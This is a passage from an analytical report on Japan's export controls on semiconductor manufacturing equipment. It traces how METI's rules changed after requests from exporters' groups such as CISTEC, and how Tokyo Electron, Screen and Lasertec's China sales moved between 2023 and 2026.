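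As in 2023, METI accepted suggestions that clarified the wording without changing its intended meaning. The effect on exports was probably small. The correction to the heading may even have favoured wider control, since the final wording covers parts and accessories as well as complete machines. Exporters wanted the rule to be clear even where this would not release any goods from control.

The request about computers with advanced chips is a more direct test of the level playing field argument. Japanese companies receive technical documents from an American chip company to help them use its processors. CISTEC said that American rules did not control these documents, while METI's draft would require a licence each time a company shared them with a research partner abroad. CISTEC called the level playing field a basic principle that METI had followed in the past. METI kept the control anyway,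 although dropping it would have satisfied exporters and matched American rules. It must have had another reason, perhaps a preference for treating these computers like others on the list.

The same threshold can also affect companies differently in Japan and the United States. CISTEC said the American controls on two of the three kinds of design software applied to sales to named companies, all then in mainland China, while the third applied to a group of countries and Macau. Japan's draft required a licence for every destination and allowed only the stricter type of bulk licence. Japanese companies could therefore face more paperwork even where METI had copied the American technical description.

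CISTEC also objected to the treatment of goods that Japan had controlled for years. METI had moved older mask entries into the group of important and emerging technologies, which brought stricter licensing. CISTEC accepted that the government could decide how strictly to control new items, but argued that going beyond the international regimes for existing items broke with past policy.

### Six months on the old bulk licences

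CISTEC's most practical request was for METI to let exporters apply for individual licences before the new rules took effect if they had already signed contracts for delivery afterwards. Some goods were about to move from the special general bulk licence, which covers many customers, to the specific bulk licence, which is tied to one. CISTEC said that the specific bulk licence was much harder to obtain, so exporters would have to seek individual licences.

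METI gave exporters time to prepare. Under its notice of 3 April 2025, goods and technology that moved to the specific bulk licence kept their old terms until 28 November, six months after the amendment took effect and almost eight months after the notice. The transition did not cover machines that METI had newly added to the list, which needed licences from 28 May.

The evidence that the comments led to this transition is fairly strong. CISTEC raised the problem before METI settled the text, and METI addressed the same goods and the same risk to contracts. If the draft had already contained a six-month transition, CISTEC would have had much less reason to ask for early applications. The notice's document number suggests that it was registered on 18 March, 17 days after CISTEC's letter. Alignment with Washington does not explain a transition between two types of Japanese bulk licence.

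But METI had its own reason to avoid a sudden change, because exporters without a specific bulk licence would all have sent it individual applications at about the same time. Other companies or associations may also have asked for a transition. The transition only delayed the stricter licence, which still applied to the goods from November.

### The amendment of November 2025

METI amended the rules again on 14 November 2025. Its outline lists changes to the controls on spray dryers and on the broad group of important and emerging technologies, and reviews of both types of bulk licence. That group includes the chipmaking equipment, but the outline's summary does not name any chipmaking machine. Most of the list changes took effect on 14 February 2026.

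Exporters got three months' notice this time instead of the usual two. CISTEC called this unusual and thought METI had wanted to avoid a start around the New Year holiday. The ordinance also contained a clause on applying for licences before the changes took effect. In March, CISTEC had asked for early applications, but only for contracts affected by the move to a stricter bulk licence. The similarity suggests that METI took up the idea, but the clause also helps officials spread out their work.

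As with the overlay limit, METI made the control on advanced chips more precise at exporters' request, and followed the American approach. CISTEC had complained in March that the method for calculating a chip's processing performance was unclear, and had asked METI to keep its measures consistent with American ones. The November notice, in METI's corrected text, defines performance as twice the number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The United States uses the same formula.

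No later change to the technical specifications of chipmaking machines was apparent by December 2026.

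## Did companies get the predictable licensing they asked for?

Exporters got fairly clear rules for shipping unlisted chip equipment to China, but little to help them predict METI's decision on a listed machine. Before signing a contract, an exporter wants to know whether METI lists the machine, whether METI will accept the customer, what evidence it must supply and how long the review will take. Exporters can answer the first question reasonably well from the goods ordinance and the notices. CISTEC's requests on licensing practice were mostly about customers and evidence.

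A bulk licence removes most of the uncertainty. METI allows bulk licences for 42 countries and regions, so an approved exporter can ship a listed etching machine to Taiwan without seeking approval for that order. The exporter normally needs an individual licence to ship the same machine to China, so it may accept an order and start building without knowing whether it can deliver.

Exporters can find out which documents to file for an individual licence and where to file them, but not how METI will weigh the application. METI sorts destinations into groups, each with its own set of documents. Under the notice that METI amended in November 2025, chip equipment bound for one group needs document set A, which the exporter files at a regional bureau. Two other groups require set B2 or set C, and those applications go to METI's headquarters. METI accepts set A for a further group of destinations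 for many other listed goods, but not for chip equipment.

### The requests of April 2023

In its general paper of 28 April 2023, CISTEC made six requests about how METI should run the new controls.

| Request | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less investigation of military use by exporters | METI's advisers wanted the government to share more information, but also wanted exporters to check more | Partly met |
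| A government list of end users of concern | METI introduced a list for conventional weapons in 2025, but a listing does not trigger a licence for unlisted chip equipment | Partly met |
| Case-by-case treatment of spare parts and signed contracts | Individual licensing allows this, but METI's decisions are not public | Unknown |
| Case-by-case treatment of machines that also make older chips | The same | Unknown |
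| Treatment in line with allies' for Japanese and allied plants in China | METI's advisers recommended coordinating licence reviews, but not for this purpose | Not met in the published rules |
| A desk for face-to-face consultation | METI answered questions about the catch-all control by e-mail | Partly met |

The request about military use arose because such use is hard for an equipment maker to check. It depends on where the chips end up, since the machines that make them do not go into weapons. CISTEC expected the main military uses to be in command, communications, intelligence and surveillance systems, which an equipment maker has little means of investigating. Chinese law makes this harder, because information about end uses and end users can count as "important data", which a Chinese company needs official approval to send abroad. CISTEC asked METI to rely more on information from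 allied governments when reviewing applications and when companies consulted it beforehand.

The 2023 rule also covered parts and accessories made specially for the listed machines. CISTEC feared that if METI refused all of these, Japanese companies could not maintain machines they had already sold and might have to cancel orders they had already accepted. It recognised that METI could not approve a sale if doubts about military use remained, but it wanted METI to decide each case on its facts and to coordinate with the Netherlands, where the same issue had come up.

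CISTEC had a similar worry about listed machines that can also make older chips. Before July 2023, an exporter could generally sell one to China unless METI told it to apply for a licence. After that, the exporter needed a licence even if the customer made only low-end chips. METI could be flexible about such machines and spare parts without changing the rule, because it reviews each licence application individually.

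CISTEC wanted METI to follow an American precedent for plants in China owned by Japanese or allied companies. Washington normally refused licences for advanced Chinese factories, but it had promised to review applications for foreign-owned plants case by case if the owner came from a country it did not regard as a concern. It would consider the level of technology, the end user and the standard of compliance. Without a similar Japanese policy, a Japanese-owned plant might get a licence for an American machine but not for a Japanese one.

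### Why exporters wanted a list of buyers

Exporters have a reason to ask for a list of suspect customers, even though every name on it could mean lost sales. Without a list, each company has to identify those customers itself and carries the legal risk if it misses one.

A public list also makes competition fairer, because it warns all exporters about the same suspect firms. In its April 2024 report, METI's subcommittee described how the catch-all control for conventional weapons put careful companies at a disadvantage. An exporter to China needed a licence under that control only if METI sent it a notice requiring one. Some companies avoided consulting METI about doubtful sales because it might respond with such a notice. If two Japanese companies received the same enquiry from a suspect Chinese firm, the one that consulted METI might have to apply for a licence, while a rival that didn't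 could ship without one.

CISTEC also repeated its January argument that exporters needed the backing of Japanese rules when they turned down Chinese orders. If the Japanese government had listed a customer, a company that refused to supply it could expect official support. CISTEC accepted that Japan could not simply copy the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Washington considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. But it thought some of those organisations also posed a risk to Japan.

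CISTEC saw no legal obstacle either. METI already published a Foreign User List for weapons of mass destruction, and Japan had named banned recipients under its sanctions on Russia. CISTEC hoped that the G7 countries would eventually agree on which users to worry about and apply a common control.

### The petition and the advisers' report

On 16 January 2024, while the subcommittee was still meeting, two CISTEC committees sent METI a comprehensive petition on the export control system. CISTEC had also raised problems with the catch-all control separately, according to its report on its committees' work that year (CISTEC, 2024). That submission drew on a study of how far exporters should verify what they learn about end uses and end users. CISTEC expected METI to change the rules after the subcommittee reported, and said industry needed to press for clarity, predictability and a level playing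 field.

When the subcommittee published its report on 24 April, CISTEC said that the report reflected a fair number of CISTEC's concerns and requests, and it later gave the catch-all control as an example. This is hard to check against the discussions themselves because the materials and minutes of the meetings are closed to the public, according to *Japan export control update*, a law firm's newsletter (Nakajima, Sakurada and colleagues, 2024).

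The recommendation on end users is the best evidence for CISTEC's claim. The subcommittee said the government should tell exporters about customers suspected of involvement in conventional weapons. It considered publishing the names (as the United States does), sharing them privately (as Britain and South Korea do), or combining the two. It also wanted METI to consider how convenient each method would be for exporters, such as whether they could cite the information to a customer as their reason for ending a deal. CISTEC had similarly argued a year earlier that a Japanese list would help companies that refused Chinese orders.

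The subcommittee had already called for information sharing in 2021, and allied governments were already doing it. Exporters are therefore more likely to have raised the concern about explaining a refusal to a customer than to have prompted the whole recommendation. The executive director of CISTEC again attended as an observer, so he could have raised the concern there.

Exporters got a mixed answer on investigating customers and technology. The subcommittee said METI should respond actively to requests for advice and provide information on goods and suspect users. But it also said exporters needed to do more to check whether customers had military business and whether their technology could have military uses. It warned that the Japanese economy could contract if METI demanded more than the law required and exporters became too cautious. The ministry's English overview, *Subcommittee on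 Security Export Control Policy Interim Report (April 2024)* (2024), lists "transparency, and predictability" among the aims of sharing more information with the private sector.

The subcommittee asked METI to say in advance how long a procedure would take, but only for transfers of technology. Under a new system, companies would notify METI before they moved certain important technologies abroad, for example by shifting production to a foreign subsidiary. METI would discuss the risks with the company and require a licence only if it still had concerns. According to METI's overview, the system does not apply to exports of goods, so it did not help a company waiting for a licence to ship an etching machine.

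The subcommittee also shared CISTEC's general aim of coordinating with allies, but wanted a different kind of coordination. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell one another when they refuse a licence, but another member can still approve a similar sale without consulting the country that refused. The buyer may then get the technology elsewhere. To close that gap, the subcommittee wanted Japan and its allies to exchange information about refusals and suspect users, and to coordinate how they review applications.

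This could make competition fairer, since a Japanese maker would be less likely to lose an order to a foreign rival after METI refused it a licence. But it would do so by making refusals more effective, whereas CISTEC had asked for coordination that would help Japanese and allied plants in China get equipment. The subcommittee suggested simpler procedures under the catch-all control for exports to allies and partners, but these would depend on the destination country, so a Japanese-owned factory in China would not benefit.

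Exporters did better on routine parts. METI had already extended a bulk licence to pumps and valves for chip production, as the subcommittee had recommended in 2021. In 2024 the subcommittee proposed the same treatment for pressure gauges and for parts of cross-flow filters, which METI controls to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The subcommittee saw little risk that customers would divert them from chipmaking, and METI had experience reviewing them. The new licence would cover exports to countries outside the international control regimes, subject to conditions.

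The subcommittee did not propose anything similar for the 23 types of advanced equipment. METI had limited staff for reviews and inspections, and the subcommittee wanted it to spend less time on low-risk exports and more on high-risk ones, which helps explain the decision. This approach helped exporters of pressure gauges, but companies exporting advanced deposition machines to China could expect closer attention.

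### What the wider business associations wanted

Keidanren showed little interest in licensing practice. In its June trade proposals, *Toward the Fair, Equitable, Resilient and Sustainable Trade and Investment Environment* (2024), the federation called for a consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement on which technologies to control. It also wanted members of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, to cooperate against the evasion of export controls, mainly to make sanctions on Russia work. It made no request about bulk licences, end-user lists or METI's reviews.

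Its Wassenaar proposal would have been difficult to carry out because every member, including Russia, has to agree before Wassenaar adds an item. METI had avoided this problem in 2023 by working with only a few countries.

Keidanren was closer to CISTEC on retaliation. It said Japanese companies risked being "caught in the middle" if they stopped a transaction over human rights abuses and the other side retaliated. It also proposed letting CPTPP members take joint countermeasures when a country outside the agreement put economic pressure on one of them. CISTEC hoped a Japanese list of users would give exporters their government's backing, while Keidanren wanted trade agreements to deter the pressure. Under either proposal, a company still wouldn't know whether METI would approve its next shipment to China.

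The Japan Foreign Trade Council (2024), which represents trading companies, made more practical requests in August. It accepted that Japan should bring its catch-all control for conventional weapons into line with those of its allies, but feared that companies would accidentally fail to file a required application if the tests were unclear. It asked METI to cover fewer items and to publish a list of easy-to-apply warning signs, or "red flags". The subcommittee had recommended both in April, so the council was trying to hold METI to the plan as much as to change it.

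The council also asked METI to set an end date for exporters' duties after a sale. Exporters had to track listed goods and report on them until the owner scrapped them or used them up. For a long-lived machine, that can mean many years of work after an approved sale. The council said that tracking so many items accurately for so long was extremely hard, and that old equipment posed little risk.

### Chip equipment and the 2025 catch-all reform

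METI put most of the subcommittee's plan for conventional weapons into effect in 2025. It kept its power to send an exporter a notice requiring a licence for any unlisted goods. It also began requiring exporters to check certain "specified goods" themselves when shipping to China and most other countries outside the group with the most trusted export controls.

The check starts with the product's customs code. If METI has specified that code, the exporter needs a licence if it knows that the goods will help someone develop, make or use conventional weapons. If it doesn't know this, it must consider whether the customer has done such work or plans to. A customer on METI's new user list for conventional weapons meets this test. The exporter then goes through the warning signs in a guideline, and it must apply for a licence unless the goods clearly will not be used for weapons. Companies may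 take these steps in any order.

METI appears to have left chip equipment out of the specified goods. In the public comments on the reform, one exporter said it understood that the new duty did not cover chipmaking and inspection equipment, and asked whether parts such as wafer-handling robots were also excluded. METI did not dispute this understanding. It replied that exporters should go by the customs codes in the ordinance, and need not check the end use or user of a product whose code was not listed. Parts were covered only if their own codes were listed.

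Suppose a Chinese company on the new user list orders two unlisted products from Japan, an optical instrument for chemical analysis and an older etching machine. METI has specified the instrument's customs code, so the exporter has to work through the guideline and may need a licence. The exporter needs no licence for the etching machine under the conventional weapons control unless METI sends it a notice. The catch-all control for weapons of mass destruction still applies to both products.

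A company may still have to make the checks when it ships parts separately from an exempt machine. For example, METI specified integrated circuits, so the checks may apply to a replacement chip shipped on its own.

Neither METI's reply nor the subcommittee's criteria explain why chip equipment was left out. The subcommittee had recommended concentrating on goods of high security concern and on goods whose use the exporter could verify, such as equipment that the exporter has to install or maintain at the customer's site. Large chipmaking machines fit that description well, so on the second criterion one might have expected METI to include them.

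The most likely explanation is that METI focused on things that can go into a weapon. When a commenter asked why METI had included the optical instruments, METI said the code contained items on an international list based on parts found in Russian weapons in Ukraine. A chipmaking machine can help make such parts but doesn't go into the weapon itself. METI may also have thought its equipment list already covered the machines that worried it most.

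Alignment with the United States does not explain the exemption well, because the American end-use control covers unlisted machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. Fear of Chinese retaliation fits better, since a new check on all chip equipment would have affected a large trade with China, but METI did not mention this concern. The industry may also have influenced the exemption. The subcommittee said it narrowed the range of goods because of the burden on exporters, who had asked for a narrow range. But CISTEC did not request this exemption in its April 2023 paper, and a general wish for fewer specified goods is weak evidence that the equipment makers obtained it.

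### What the new user list was worth

METI's new list of buyers gave CISTEC much of what it had asked for, but it was less useful for chip equipment than CISTEC had hoped. Machines on the export control list need a licence for China whoever buys them. For other machines, the conventional weapons control does not require a licence just because the buyer is on METI's list. An equipment maker can still treat a customer's name on the buyer list as a sign that METI is likely to object to a sale.

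An exporter cannot treat a customer's absence from METI's list of suspect users as approval. METI told commenters that an exporter might still need a licence for an unlisted customer if the exporter had information pointing to weapons work. Other comments asked METI to name as many suspect users as possible and to find a way to share information about those it did not name. METI said only that it would take these comments into account in future.

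Exporters largely failed to limit how much they had to investigate. One commenter asked METI to confirm that information found in paid company databases would not count against an exporter. Otherwise, a company that researched its customers thoroughly could have to apply for licences that a less careful rival could avoid. The commenter warned that this would discourage companies from checking. METI did not give that assurance. It pointed to its existing rule that exporters must not close their eyes to inconvenient information, and said it would promote fairness through outreach and better-targeted inspections.

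METI gave clear answers to some questions about customers. It normally treats each legal entity as a single user, so if one division of a Chinese company supplies the arms industry, an exporter selling to a civilian division must treat the whole company as involved in weapons. The exporter can still sell without a licence if, under the guideline, its goods clearly will not be used for weapons.

Other common cases remained unresolved. Exporters asked what to do if a Chinese customer held certificates for military work, or if they knew a product would go into chipmaking equipment but knew nothing about its use after that. METI replied that it could not give a general answer and told them to e-mail the division that reviews licences. It promised to publish answers to questions that could be generalised.

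In 2023, CISTEC asked for a face-to-face consultation desk for the equipment controls. METI partly met this request by answering questions by e-mail, but those questions were about the catch-all control. A private reply can help an exporter with a sale, but its competitors don't see the answer. Until METI publishes it, two companies with similar customers may reach different conclusions.

METI gave companies six months after promulgation to prepare for this reform, compared with about two months for the changes to the equipment list. One commenter, who thought the rules would start in June, objected that companies would need at least a year to update their computer systems. METI replied that it planned to start the rules six months after promulgation, not in June.

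METI also did little to simplify the law. The subcommittee had acknowledged that industry wanted simpler rules, but treated this as a medium- to long-term matter. Several commenters raised the issue again in 2025, including an exporter who said that even people with export control experience struggled to understand the orders. METI mostly promised to explain the system better on its website. In June 2025, CISTEC was still writing material to supplement its January 2024 petition.

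One set of comments nevertheless welcomed the reform as a result of dialogue with industry. According to these comments, METI had kept the cases that needed a licence to a minimum and had made competition fairer by naming the goods and users that concerned it. This is a reasonable judgement on the catch-all control. METI said it introduced the new duty because allied governments had similar controls, so exporters' influence is easier to see in the duty's scope and in how companies were supposed to comply.

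### The missing figures on China

Exporters could judge their chances better if they knew how METI had decided earlier applications. METI's published documents on these reforms contain very little about that. In slides from June 2024, METI listed "applications" and "refusals" as a topic in its overview of the list control but gave no numbers there. The subcommittee reported that the share of applications filed electronically had risen from about 47% in fiscal 2014 to about 90% in fiscal 2022. It did not report how many applications for chip equipment going to China METI approved or refused, or how long its reviews took.

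Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether METI granted CISTEC's requests for case-by-case treatment. METI might approve most spare parts quickly and refuse most new machines, or it might take months to decide on either. Trade statistics are no substitute because they do not separate listed machines from unlisted ones.

METI could publish the number of applications for each destination, the share it approved and the typical review time without naming any customer. These totals alone would help an exporter decide what delivery date to promise. A large company such as Tokyo Electron can learn some of this from its own applications, but a small supplier making its first sale to China has much less information.

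## What did the companies do once the rules applied?

Tokyo Electron sold more to China after July 2023 than before. Its China sales rose from 527 billion yen in the year to March 2023 to about 1 trillion yen in the year to March 2025, then fell by nearly a fifth the following year. Screen's China sales also rose and later fell. Lasertec had less at stake, because Chinese factories cannot get the EUV lithography machines that its most advanced products support.

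### Tokyo Electron's China sales

| Year to March | Group sales (billion yen) | China's share | Sales to China (billion yen) | Sales elsewhere (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,209 | 24% | 527 | 1,682 |
| 2024 | 1,831 | 44% (press figure) | about 805 | about 1,025 |
| 2025 | 2,432 | 42% | about 1,020 | about 1,410 |
| 2026 | 2,444 | 34.1% | about 833 | about 1,610 |

The group totals for the first three years come from the annual securities reports that Tokyo Electron filed in 2024 and 2025. The first China figure is from Statista's *Sales of Tokyo Electron Ltd. in fiscal year 2023, by region* (2023), which cites the company. That puts China's share at 24%, slightly above the 23% that press reports often give. The China figures for the other three years are the group total multiplied by China's share.

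The 44% figure is consistent with the quarterly figures. China's share was 39.3% in April to June 2023 and had reached 50% a year later, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, citing Nikkei Asia. The 42% figure comes from remarks Tokyo Electron's finance head made to Nikkei, which the market research firm TrendForce summarised in December 2025. Nikkei called that year "fiscal 2024", but Tokyo Electron uses that label for the year before, so the two percentages are easy to mix up. The investment research site Envalith gives 34.1% for the latest full year.

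### Why the rise does not show that the rules were weak

China's share depends on sales everywhere else as well:

share = C ÷ (C + R),

where C is sales to China and R is sales to the rest of the world. In the year to March 2024, C rose by about 280 billion yen and R fell by more than 650 billion. If R had stayed at 1,682 billion yen, China's share would have risen to only about 32%. Weak demand elsewhere therefore accounts for about half of the increase, or a little more. In Tokyo Electron's *第61期定時株主総会 その他の電子提供措置事項* (2024), a report to shareholders, the company explained that demand for PCs and smartphones had run its course.

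The apparent boom in Tokyo Electron's sales to China was also partly a recovery from an unusually low starting point. The American rules of October 2022 reduced those sales halfway through the year to March 2023. The company had sold 181 billion yen of equipment to China in the quarter before the rules. It sold an average of about 201 billion a quarter in the year to March 2024, only 11% more.

That still leaves a real increase. Tokyo Electron credited part of its growth in the year to March 2025 to Chinese investment in mature chips, which it linked to China's drive to make more of its own chips. METI designed its list for advanced production, so many of the machines for mature-chip factories needed no licence. The company has an interest in describing its Chinese business this way, and a machine bought for an older production line can sometimes do more advanced work. But demand from many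 new mature-chip factories fits the customer figures. Japanese companies must name any customer that accounts for 10% or more of sales, and for the year to March 2024 Tokyo Electron named only Samsung, so no Chinese customer reached that share.

Stockpiling is harder to separate from this. The rush to ship before 23 July 2023 cannot explain the annual figure, because Tokyo Electron's China sales rose from 154 billion yen in April to June to an average of about 217 billion yen a quarter over the next nine months. But Chinese buyers had reason to keep stockpiling after 23 July, because they could still buy unlisted machines freely and could expect METI or Washington to list more of them later, as both did.

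Some of the sales may also have been of listed machines exported under licence. Neither METI's published figures nor Tokyo Electron's regional sales figures separate these from sales of unlisted machines. If licensed sales were large, METI may have granted licences generously even though the list was strict. If they were small, the growth came mostly from machines METI had chosen not to control. A critic of the rules might want stricter licensing in the first case and a longer list in the second.

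Hayakawa and colleagues' trade study has the same limitation, because Japan's export data do not separate listed machines from unlisted ones. Listed machines reaching advanced Chinese factories without a licence would be much better evidence that the rules were weak.

Tokyo Electron's sales show that METI's controls left it with a large and growing business in China. This suited the company and matched METI's stated aim of restricting advanced equipment without stopping trade in the rest, so it is unclear from the sales whose preference decided the outcome.

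### Why China sales fell from 2025

China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from above 40% to 34.3% in the January to March quarter of 2025. On its results call, the company said the share fell because shipments had been pulled forward into earlier quarters and investment by emerging Chinese customers had peaked (AllMind, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*). It also expected a weak first half the following year because of the early shipments, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2025 earnings summary*.

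In August 2023, Kawai predicted that Chinese demand would last. It did for the rest of that year and most of 2024, but by 2025 his company was saying that some of the demand came from customers buying earlier than they otherwise would have.

METI's ten new equipment entries probably did not start the decline. They took effect on 28 May 2025, after the first weak quarter had ended. METI had published its draft in January, so customers buying ahead of the new rules should have raised sales between January and May. Fear of the American controls of December 2024 is a more likely reason for earlier shipments, though the company did not name a particular rule.

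The new entries may have made the decline worse. Envalith reported that Tokyo Electron's share of the etching equipment market fell in the year to March 2026, and that regulation had shifted the timing of some deliveries. METI had widened its etching controls in May 2025. One can't attribute the lost share to METI without knowing which country's regulation shifted the deliveries, but this is the closest the results come to showing that controls directly affected sales.

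Tokyo Electron's sales for the year to March 2026 were 2,444 billion yen, about 6% below the 2,600 billion it had forecast in spring 2025. Chiang and Hsiao report in *Tokyo Electron revises profit outlook amid China sales slowdown and market shifts* that when the company cut its profit forecast during 2025, it cited slower sales in China and changes in customers' investment plans. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year (4Q) Earnings Preview* also attributes the weaker outlook mainly to the reversal of the previous year's Chinese demand.

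Other Japanese makers had a similar year. Tokyo Electron, Screen, Kokusai Electric, Advantest and Disco together sold 1.47 trillion yen of equipment in China in the year to March 2026. Citing the same Nikkei report, Global Times put the fall from the previous year at 12% and TrendForce put it at 10%. The decline was concentrated in front-end machines, which form circuits on the wafer. According to TrendForce (2026), combined China sales at Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai fell nearly 20%, while Advantest and Disco, which make machines for testing, cutting and packaging chips, continued to grow.

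Export controls could explain this pattern, because nearly all of METI's equipment entries concern front-end machines. Competition from Chinese makers could also explain it. TrendForce reported that they were taking market share from Japanese, American and European companies, and pointed to China's share of ASML's sales, which fell by eight percentage points to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. But that is weak evidence, since the share would also fall if customers elsewhere bought more.

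A year earlier, in Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears of Chinese Rivals Catching Up* (2025), Kawai had argued that Tokyo Electron's technology was advancing faster than that of its Chinese rivals, partly because it worked closely with contract chipmakers. Both views could be right if Chinese makers were winning orders for machines that make older chips while Tokyo Electron extended its lead in machines for AI chips. In that case, Tokyo Electron would be losing ground in the part of the Chinese market that METI had left open to it.

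China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales had fallen to 27% by the January–March quarter of 2026. In December 2025, the company's finance head had said it was unclear whether the share would fall below 30% in the year to March 2027.

### Screen and Lasertec

Screen's results showed roughly the same pattern. It reported record revenue for the nine months to December 2024, driven mainly by demand from China and Taiwan, according to Quartr's *SCREEN Holdings (7735) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. In the year to March 2026, its chip equipment sales fell 6.5%. Envalith reported that sales to China and the United States fell while sales to Taiwan rose.

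METI's May 2025 expansion of controls on cleaning equipment might have cost Screen some Chinese orders. But Japan's controls do not explain the fall in sales to the United States, because exporters can use bulk licences for shipments there. Screen sold less equipment to contract chipmakers overall that year, which could account for the declines in both countries.

Screen Holdings told investors that it was closely monitoring regulatory risks in China. It also said a major Chinese project had been delayed, according to Stock Analysis' *SCREEN Holdings Earnings Call Transcripts*. The summary doesn't identify the business involved, and Screen also makes display equipment, so the delay may have had nothing to do with chips. By summer 2026 Screen had raised its sales forecast for the year ending March 2027 to 743 billion yen, citing strong demand for AI, memory and logic chips.

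Lasertec's business rose and fell with that of a few leading chipmakers outside China. Its customers include the world's three largest chip manufacturers, and South Korea was its largest market for chip-related equipment in the nine months to March 2026, according to Envalith's accounts of Lasertec's business and results. Sales of that equipment fell 6.7% over those nine months, but orders were recovering. Lasertec's *Business Report* (2026) states that total orders rose from 105 billion yen to 238 billion in the year to June 2026 and that AI data centres were driving the market.

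The control on EUV mask inspection probably cost Lasertec little in either the weak period or the strong one. The company could accept it more easily than Tokyo Electron could accept broad controls on etching or deposition. So if Lasertec said nothing about the rule, that would be poor evidence that the industry approved of METI's list.

### What Tokyo Electron told investors about the rules

Tokyo Electron describes export controls in its filings as a risk to manage. In its 2025 securities report, it warned that unexpected changes in security policy or regulation could raise its costs or restrict its business, but it did not estimate by how much. In November 2022, by contrast, Kawai had blamed American sanctions for about half of a cut in the company's sales forecast.

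The company may have had no comparable loss to report from METI's rules. Its sales to China were growing when the first list took effect, and METI had given two months' notice. Some effects of controls are also hard to measure, such as orders that customers never place because they doubt a licence will be granted.

In the same report, the company says it prepares for new rules by following changes in export regulation, working out its response in advance, and talking with policy authorities, industry bodies and outside experts. By its own account, then, it has regular contact with policymakers, but it gives no indication of what it asks them for, or whether it talks with METI, Washington or both.

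The report also does not criticise METI's controls. Such criticism is unlikely in a filing for investors, especially from a company that needs the ministry's approval for individual exports. SEAJ had openly opposed broad American controls in 2020, but it was then writing to a foreign government about a rule that did not yet exist. Its members risked more by criticising a Japanese rule already in force, and they could raise problems privately or through CISTEC.

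Tokyo Electron described a fairly conventional compliance system. A chief compliance officer oversees the main sites in Japan and abroad, and employees can report suspected violations through a group-wide channel. The company lists 16 main risks, with geopolitics and regulation as separate items, and each risk has an owner who reports to a risk committee. The chief executive attends quarterly reviews of the most pressing risks. The company updated the list in the year to March 2025 but did not connect any of these arrangements to the 2023 controls. Information on Screen's compliance work comes mainly from the account of inspections it gave to CISTEC.

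### Did the companies follow the government's priorities?

The companies may have done more than the law required, for instance by turning away lawful Chinese orders to please METI. Global Times wrote that some foreign competitors had "voluntarily relinquished" market share in China. But falling sales don't show whether the seller withdrew or the customer went elsewhere, and companies seldom announce the orders they decline.

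Tokyo Electron does not appear to have voluntarily retreated from China before 2025. Its sales there nearly doubled in two years. In March 2025 it still had 1,058 employees at its Shanghai subsidiary and 53 at a factory in Kunshan, and it reported no closures or sales of facilities that would significantly reduce its capacity to produce or sell.

Tokyo Electron's new investment was going elsewhere, though. The major projects in its 2025 report were in Japan and South Korea, including a 104 billion yen plant in Miyagi that would increase production capacity there by 250%. This fits the Japanese government's wish for more chip-related manufacturing at home, but ordinary business reasons could also explain it. The company already makes most of its machines in Japan, and its two largest customers were Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

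The company planned to pay for all these projects with its own money. Its accounts for March 2025 show that state subsidies and similar grants had reduced the book value of its property and equipment by 1.6 billion yen, out of a total of 442 billion. The 1.6 billion would not include any research grants recorded elsewhere, but the grants for buildings and machines were clearly too small to make up for losing the Chinese market.

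Indirect support through customers matters more. Japan has spent heavily on subsidies for new chip factories, which need equipment. They include TSMC's in Kumamoto and one that the start-up Rapidus is building in Hokkaido. Tokyo Electron's sales in Japan rose 26% in the year to March 2026, which Envalith linked to new domestic factories. The increase was roughly 50 billion yen, about a quarter of the sales it lost in China that year.

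METI regulates Tokyo Electron's exports and also funds some of its customers, so the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the ministry. METI has a reason to protect the company too, because Japan's chip programme depends on strong equipment makers. Tokyo Electron spent 250 billion yen on research in the year to March 2025, and it pays for that research out of worldwide sales that include China. If METI kept a control narrow to preserve that income, it could have done so for its own industrial policy, without the company asking.

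### The trade secrets case in Taiwan

Tokyo Electron faced a serious legal case in these years, but it concerned trade secrets, not exports. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court fined the company's Taiwan unit 150 million Taiwan dollars (about 5 million US dollars) over the theft of sensitive TSMC technology. The court found that Chen Li-ming, who had worked for TSMC before joining Tokyo Electron, obtained the material through former colleagues. According to WOKV, an American radio station, he photographed and copied it to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids to supply TSMC.

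Tokyo Electron had dismissed an employee involved in the case by the time prosecutors brought charges in August 2025. It said then that its internal investigation had not confirmed any leak of the confidential information, and it has denied involvement as an organisation. After the verdict, its Taiwan unit said that it took the ruling seriously and would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). The case raises doubts about how well the company supervised its staff, but it has no bearing on whether the company followed METI's rules, because the court case was about secrets passing from a customer to its supplier.

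In October 2025 a US congressional investigation named Tokyo Electron among the companies supplying important equipment to Chinese chipmakers. According to the investor site Simply Wall St, the investigation pointed to gaps in the regulations, and lawmakers called for wider bans.

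## How did Japan respond to US pressure on servicing and older equipment?

Japan gave the United States much of what it wanted on new equipment but little on servicing. METI added ten entries to its equipment list in 2025. A year later, Japanese companies could still repair machines in advanced Chinese factories, including machines they now needed a licence to sell there. Japan's reasons are harder to establish, because the best accounts of the talks rely on anonymous sources.

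### What Washington wanted

The dispute arose from a difference between the American and Japanese rules. The American rules of October 2022 stopped American companies from servicing machines in advanced Chinese chip factories. METI's 2023 list covered machines, their special parts and the related technology, but not repair work itself. A Japanese company could apparently fix a listed machine in China without a licence if the repair involved no controlled parts or technology.

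By 2024 the United States was holding two sets of talks with its allies, according to the Bloomberg story *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024). In one, it wanted Japan and the Netherlands to match the original American controls, particularly by limiting how much Tokyo Electron and ASML could repair restricted machines already in China. In the other, it wanted them to match measures it was still preparing on high-bandwidth memory (a component of AI systems), more types of chipmaking machine and specific Chinese companies.

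The news site Domino Theory suggested in October 2024 that Washington might also want limits on photoresists, which are used in lithography. Japanese companies dominate that market, and China still depends on them.

### Why servicing matters

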